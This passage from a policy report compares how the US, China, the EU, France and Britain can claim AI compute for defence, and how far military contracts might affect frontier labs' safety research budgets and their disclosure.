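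The list shows public goals, not spending, so Anthropic may be doing as much alignment research as before. Anthropic said it added the security goals because of its own expansion into data centers, and it didn't mention military customers. Some of the work would still be useful to those customers. One of the postponed projects tested how Anthropic's systems would operate when cut off from outside networks, as classified systems are.

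### Government money for assurance and testing

Governments also pay for AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system works as intended and stays within its limits. The Pentagon's main sponsor of this research is DARPA, its agency for advanced projects. In 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years. The campaign covered many kinds of AI research, so only part of the money went to assurance.

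Several DARPA programs work on AI assurance. GARD, which DARPA announced in 2019, developed defenses against inputs that trick a model into making mistakes. AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees of what a model can do. SABER is building a team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. These programs fit the armed forces' interest in reliability and security. Universities and contractors do much of the work, so the money adds little to a frontier lab's budget.

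Britain and the United States also fund institutes that test frontier models.

| Public funding | Amount | Time in which Anthropic would spend as much on safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| UK testing body, initial funding announced in 2023 | £100 million | Between five and six weeks |
| US testing institute, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | About three days |
| UK Alignment Project, initial fund announced in 2025 | £15 million | About six days |

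The last column uses the estimate of $22 million a week and approximate exchange rates from the time of each announcement. These are early figures, not the institutes' current budgets. The comparison understates what the institutes contribute, because their main expense is expert staff and labs give them access to models. Outside testers can also publish results that a lab's managers would prefer to ignore, and giving the lab more chips doesn't replace that.

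The Alignment Project is closer to ordinary safety research. It offers grants to outside researchers, and Amazon's cloud division provides computing for some of them. Such grants can keep a line of research going after a lab drops it, but outside researchers have far less compute than the lab and usually can't study its newest models as deeply.

The British and US governments have both given their AI safety institutes a stronger focus on national security. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it similar priorities. These changes are clearer evidence of a shift in research topics than anything in the labs' accounts, but they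 concern government research and testing, not the labs' own.

The Pentagon has also gained a role in overseeing AI safety. The Super Intelligence Force, a US government body, first met in October 2026 and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group assigned Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, to set up ways to report AI incidents. A lab that expects a contract dispute with the Pentagon might hesitate to tell the same official about its model's failures.

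### Whether a contract has changed a safety budget

The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic have explanations that don't involve military contracts. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in February 2026, but its 6% estimate can't show whether anything changed as a result, because it is a single measurement covering one week four and a half months later. The company's growth would also hide a small loss. At You's figure of fourfold annual growth in compute spending, a 5% cut would set Anthropic back by only about two weeks. Safety research could lose compute to a military customer and still have more than it had the previous quarter.

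A proper test would need labs to disclose:

- total compute each quarter, divided among customers, capability research, safety research and monitoring
- the rules for labeling work that improves both safety and capability
- how much compute safety teams requested and how much they received
- the number of safety researchers, including how many spent time on military deployments
- revenue from military contracts, and any part of it reserved for safety
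- the compute used for military customers, and the dates and sizes of any rated orders that displaced other work

The figures on requests matter because a team's budget can look stable while managers turn down every new project. The labeling rules matter because much research serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more closely can prevent accidents and also make the product more valuable.

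With these figures, researchers could compare labs before and after a contract. Suppose safety's share of compute falls from 8% to 6% at a lab that signs a contract, and from 8% to 7% at a lab that doesn't. The contract could explain the extra one-percentage-point fall, but probably not the full two points. With so few frontier labs, a new model or a security breach at one of them could easily produce the same difference. A rated order would give better evidence, because the lab would lose a known number of chips on a date it hadn't chosen.

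Some of the necessary accounting may be coming. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process." In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it would bring in independent evaluators with access to its internal data to monitor its compute figures, among other things. It could also publish those figures in its annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which already covers its progress on safety.

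Total compute is much easier to verify than the share that goes to safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip time and purpose of every workload and publish the totals. They think a company under pressure could manipulate the basic version, and that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, the error could be larger than everything Anthropic spends on safety research. The audit might therefore miss a lab that halved its safety budget to serve the Pentagon, though it could catch one that secretly moved half its chips to a new model.

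## How China and European states claim compute for defense

China's government has the broadest legal claim on AI companies' compute, but public records mostly show its armed forces buying AI through small, competitively bid contracts. France can order a defense supplier to serve its armed forces first. The European Union's priority orders cover very little AI compute, and Britain relies mainly on contracts and public supercomputers.

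### China's mobilization law

China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, for the first time since 2010, and the new version took effect on October 1. It defines mobilization as the steps the state takes to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities" (translation from China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities*, 2026).

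Once the state orders mobilization, Article 49 works much like a US rated order. Companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data, software "and so on" for military research, production or repair must meet those needs first. If a state-owned arms maker rented chips from a cloud company to train a targeting model, the cloud company would have to serve it before a civilian lab using the same data center.

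Article 49 doesn't mention computing power, according to the official text on the Communist Party website 党建网 (*《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026). But Li Weihai, dean of the national security school at the China University of Political Science and Law, told a military newspaper in October that the revision extends mobilization to the scheduling of computing power. This is one scholar's interpretation, but it is plausible because a company developing military AI needs compute as much as software.

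The state can also take the equipment itself, either temporarily (requisition) or permanently (expropriation). *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* (Kwiatkowski, 2026) points out that the 2010 version of the law covered only requisition, and that the revision has no exception for foreign companies. However, Article 51 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) already let the state expropriate property for mobilization, in return for "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses. A lab could probably claim the value of its servers, but it might get nothing for a delayed model.

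A lab that rents its chips might be no safer from requisition than one that owns them. The April 2026 draft of the revision let local governments requisition facilities and equipment that an organization "owns or uses" if state reserves couldn't meet the need in time. It also let officials compel and fine a company that refused. The final law may differ in detail, but Kwiatkowski confirms that it obliges every organization to accept requisition and expropriation.

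### Who can order mobilization

The Standing Committee of China's legislature decides on mobilization, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can act before the committee decides and report to it as they do so.

The revision added threats to China's "development interests" to the grounds for mobilization. The law doesn't define the term, and Kwiatkowski thinks it could cover foreign sanctions or export controls. On that reading, US limits on AI chip sales could help justify mobilization. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) also concludes that China might be able to use the law without being at war. There is no public sign that China had ordered mobilization under the revised law by early December.

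A company would have little chance of overturning a mobilization order. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) says the law requires special mobilization measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely. But Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* notes that Chinese courts aren't meaningfully independent of the Communist Party. In practice, the officials who order mobilization also decide how far it goes and when it ends.

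### Duties before mobilization

Even in peacetime, companies in China must answer government surveys of resources that the state could mobilize. In *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Richter and Rosen describe the information systems China has built to track these resources. If the surveys cover data centers, officials could know who holds which chips long before the state needs them.

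Datenna reports that Article 60 requires telecommunications and cybersecurity organizations, among others, to support national defense and train for it in peacetime. Chinese cloud companies operate under telecommunications licenses, so the article may well cover them. It is less clear whether it covers labs that only develop models.

The law also lets the government list types of construction projects that must meet defense requirements, and officials must consult the military before approving such projects. If the government listed data centers, the military could influence their design from the start. Private investors in listed projects would receive state support in return, much as US developers can benefit from an infrastructure designation.

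*Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* (Hoffman, 2026) argues that the April draft made AI developers accountable to wartime planning and treated models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets the state could mobilize. The analysis covers what the law allows and doesn't show that the military has taken control of Kimi K3 or any chips Moonshot uses.

### Intelligence requests

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies whether or not the country has mobilized. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 17 gives intelligence officers priority use of vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and lets them requisition these if necessary. The state must compensate the owner for any loss.

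These provisions are better suited to requesting a lab's user data or technical help than thousands of chips. They cover intelligence work, not the army's ordinary computing needs. If a company obstructs intelligence officers, its staff can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. Such requests are secret, so it isn't publicly known whether any Chinese lab has received one or tried to refuse.

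### What Chinese procurement records show

The best evidence of what the Chinese military does comes from its contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the military published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 organizations that won contracts, the study examined the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three quarters of those were companies that reported no state ownership.

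Older defense suppliers still lead the market. Of the 15 organizations with the most awards, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. The study may also overstate the "private" share, because it relied on companies' own reports and Chinese ownership records are often opaque.

Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 contracts with a listed price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The average contract would rent five or six chips for a year at the price Anthropic pays SpaceX. The study defined AI broadly enough to include robots, logistics systems and virtual reality platforms, so only part of the money could have gone to compute. Contracts of this size are unlikely to push a civilian lab out of a data center.

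Companies seem to want this work. The study counted 3,789 bidders, more than twice the number that won contracts. A small public contract can lead to larger ones that the military awards without open bidding, and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. This suggests that many companies sell to the military for ordinary commercial reasons, though it doesn't show what would happen to a company that stopped.

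Other studies show a similar pattern. *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records. CSET's 2026 study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined the Chinese military's requests rather than its purchases and concluded that the unusually specific requests were probably meant to attract commercial companies from outside the traditional defense industry. Rescana's *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List* puts that study's sample at more than 9,000 unclassified requests, most with small budgets and short deadlines.

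None of these datasets includes classified contracts, where a large purchase of compute would most likely appear. The military can also use some leading Chinese models without dealing with the lab that made them. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a contractor can install the model on the military's own servers. The private contractor 100 Trust has won some of the military's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek models. A lab can't withdraw weights it has released, so it has very little power to refuse military use of them.

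### How China directs chips and computing centers

Beijing's industrial policy gives it more influence over compute than its military contracts suggest. Since 2022, it has chosen regional hubs for large data centers under a program that moves computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper power. China's 15th Five-Year Plan has a chapter on supplying computing power, algorithms and data, and a revised cybersecurity law promotes building computing infrastructure (Jiang (2025), in *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*).

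The government also tries to influence which chips companies use. In May 2026 Li Chao, a spokesperson for China's planning agency, said the agency was guiding developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips. Such guidance could reduce a lab's useful compute even if the military takes none of its chips, because a model may run less efficiently on chips it wasn't designed for.

Companies and local governments don't always comply. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents, and found computing projects worth over $3.2 billion tied to restricted Nvidia chips. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that these included ventures backed by local governments, state-owned engineering groups and universities. The total equals only about a month of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter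 rate. It also combines plans with finished installations, so it doesn't show how many chips are running.

### EU priority orders

The EU Chips Act of 2023 contains the bloc's closest equivalent to a rated order. If a severe chip shortage threatens critical sectors, the Council, which represents national governments, can declare a crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission can then require certain chip factories to fill a particular order before others. The critical sectors include defense, so a military need could justify using this power.

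The power applies only to factories that have a special status under the act or whose owners agreed to priority orders in return for public money. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider an order if it lacks the capacity or would suffer serious hardship, and it can challenge the Commission in the EU courts. Refusing an order without justification can lead to financial penalties. Customers whose own orders are delayed as a result generally can't hold the factory liable.

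The Chips Act covers chips and the materials needed to make them, not cloud services, so a European army can't use it to claim the compute a lab rents. It would also do little to supply new AI chips, because the factory TSMC is building in Dresden will use older manufacturing processes, and Nvidia gets its leading AI chips from TSMC factories outside Europe.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers a wider range of products but gives the Commission a weaker power. When the Council has declared an emergency, the Commission can ask companies to prioritize goods critical to the response. A company can decline, but if it accepts, the request takes precedence over its other contracts, and the company can be fined for breaking its promise.

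This second act is also a poor fit for military compute. It excludes semiconductors, and its priority requests concern goods, which probably leaves out rented computing. A server might qualify even though the chips inside it wouldn't. The act is meant to keep the EU's single market working during a crisis and leaves national security to member states, so a shortage that affected only an army wouldn't be enough to invoke it.

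The EU dealt with military shortages separately in the European Defence Industry Programme, a €1.5 billion law adopted in December 2025. Its supply rules are designed for defense products such as ammunition and missiles. They might cover an AI model built for a weapon, but it would be much harder to argue that they cover a general-purpose data center.

### French requisition and priority rules

France has stronger national powers. Its military programming law for 2024 to 2030, which parliament passed in 2023, lets the cabinet requisition any goods, services, people or companies needed to counter a serious threat, whether current or foreseeable. Such threats include those that trigger France's defense commitments to its allies. In an emergency, the prime minister can order requisitions alone.

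The French power suits compute better than either EU act because it covers services. France could requisition capacity from a cloud company, and the company's civilian customers would have to wait. The government can do this only if it has no other adequate way to meet the need in time, and it must compensate the company. Refusing a lawful requisition is a crime.

A separate rule lets the French government require companies with defense contracts to carry out military work before their other commitments, including exports, even without a declared emergency. In March 2024 the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said he might use the new powers against the missile maker MBDA to speed up deliveries.

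The priority rule could affect Mistral, France's leading AI lab. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving French forces access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The agreement probably makes Mistral more likely to fall under the rule than a lab with no military contract, but there is no public sign that the ministry has used the rule against an AI company. A company that received an order under the rule could ask the administrative courts to suspend or cancel it.

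France has also bought its own classified compute. Orange and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the ministry with an AI supercomputer near Paris that is cut off from the internet. Military work on that machine takes no capacity from Mistral, although the ministry had to compete with other buyers for the chips.

### Britain's public compute and defense agreements

The British government owns some of the country's AI compute and decides who may use it. The largest public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, less than 2% of the number Anthropic rents from SpaceX. If ministers gave defense or security work more time on Isambard-AI, university researchers and startups would have to wait, but frontier labs would lose little because they don't depend on the machine.

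The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The OpenAI memorandum covers the use of AI in public services, possible investment in data centers, and cooperation on security research. It is voluntary and gives the government no right to OpenAI's chips.

The UK Ministry of Defence buys computing through ordinary contracts. In September 2025 Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract, which Google could have declined, to provide the ministry with a cloud that runs separately from Google's public one.

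Britain has no standing system of priority ratings for private compute. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. War counts as an emergency if it threatens serious damage to the country's security. The regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Courts can review the regulations. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

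### How the US compares

| Power | Who can be moved down the queue | Can a company refuse? | Who reviews the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, mobilization | Civilian customers of companies that supply military work | No | The state bodies that ordered it, with little independent court review |
| China, intelligence work | Other users of equipment or buildings that officers need | No | The same |
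| EU Chips Act | Other customers of certain chip factories | Only for lack of capacity or serious hardship | The Commission, then the EU courts |
| EU emergency act | Other customers of a company that accepts | Yes | The EU courts |
| France | Other customers of defense suppliers, or of any company under requisition | No, if the order is lawful | Administrative courts |
| Britain | Users of public machines, or of property requisitioned in an emergency | Yes, outside an emergency | Parliament and the courts |
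| United States, rated order | Customers without a rating | Only on limited grounds | The Commerce Department, then federal courts |

The US power is unusually easy to use. It covers routine peacetime purchases, whereas China's priority rule takes effect only after mobilization, and the EU and British powers require an emergency. French priority orders are the closest match, but they target companies already doing defense work. The emergency requirement in the House reform bill would bring the United States closer to European practice.

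American labs are better protected than Chinese labs once a dispute begins. Anthropic sued in public and won an injunction 17 days later. A Chinese lab has no comparable court, and the government can also affect the lab's access to chips, data center sites and state finance. The difference in independence between US and Chinese labs therefore comes more from courts that can restrain officials than from the wording of the two countries' priority laws.

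Secrecy makes it impossible to compare how much compute each military takes. China's public procurement records omit classified contracts, the Pentagon rarely publishes individual rated orders, and the French and British agreements don't disclose how many chips they cover. Informal pressure is even harder to compare. Anthropic could publish its refusal and the threats that followed, but a Chinese lab that turned down the military would have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the absence of known refusals in China is weak evidence of how willingly its labs cooperate.
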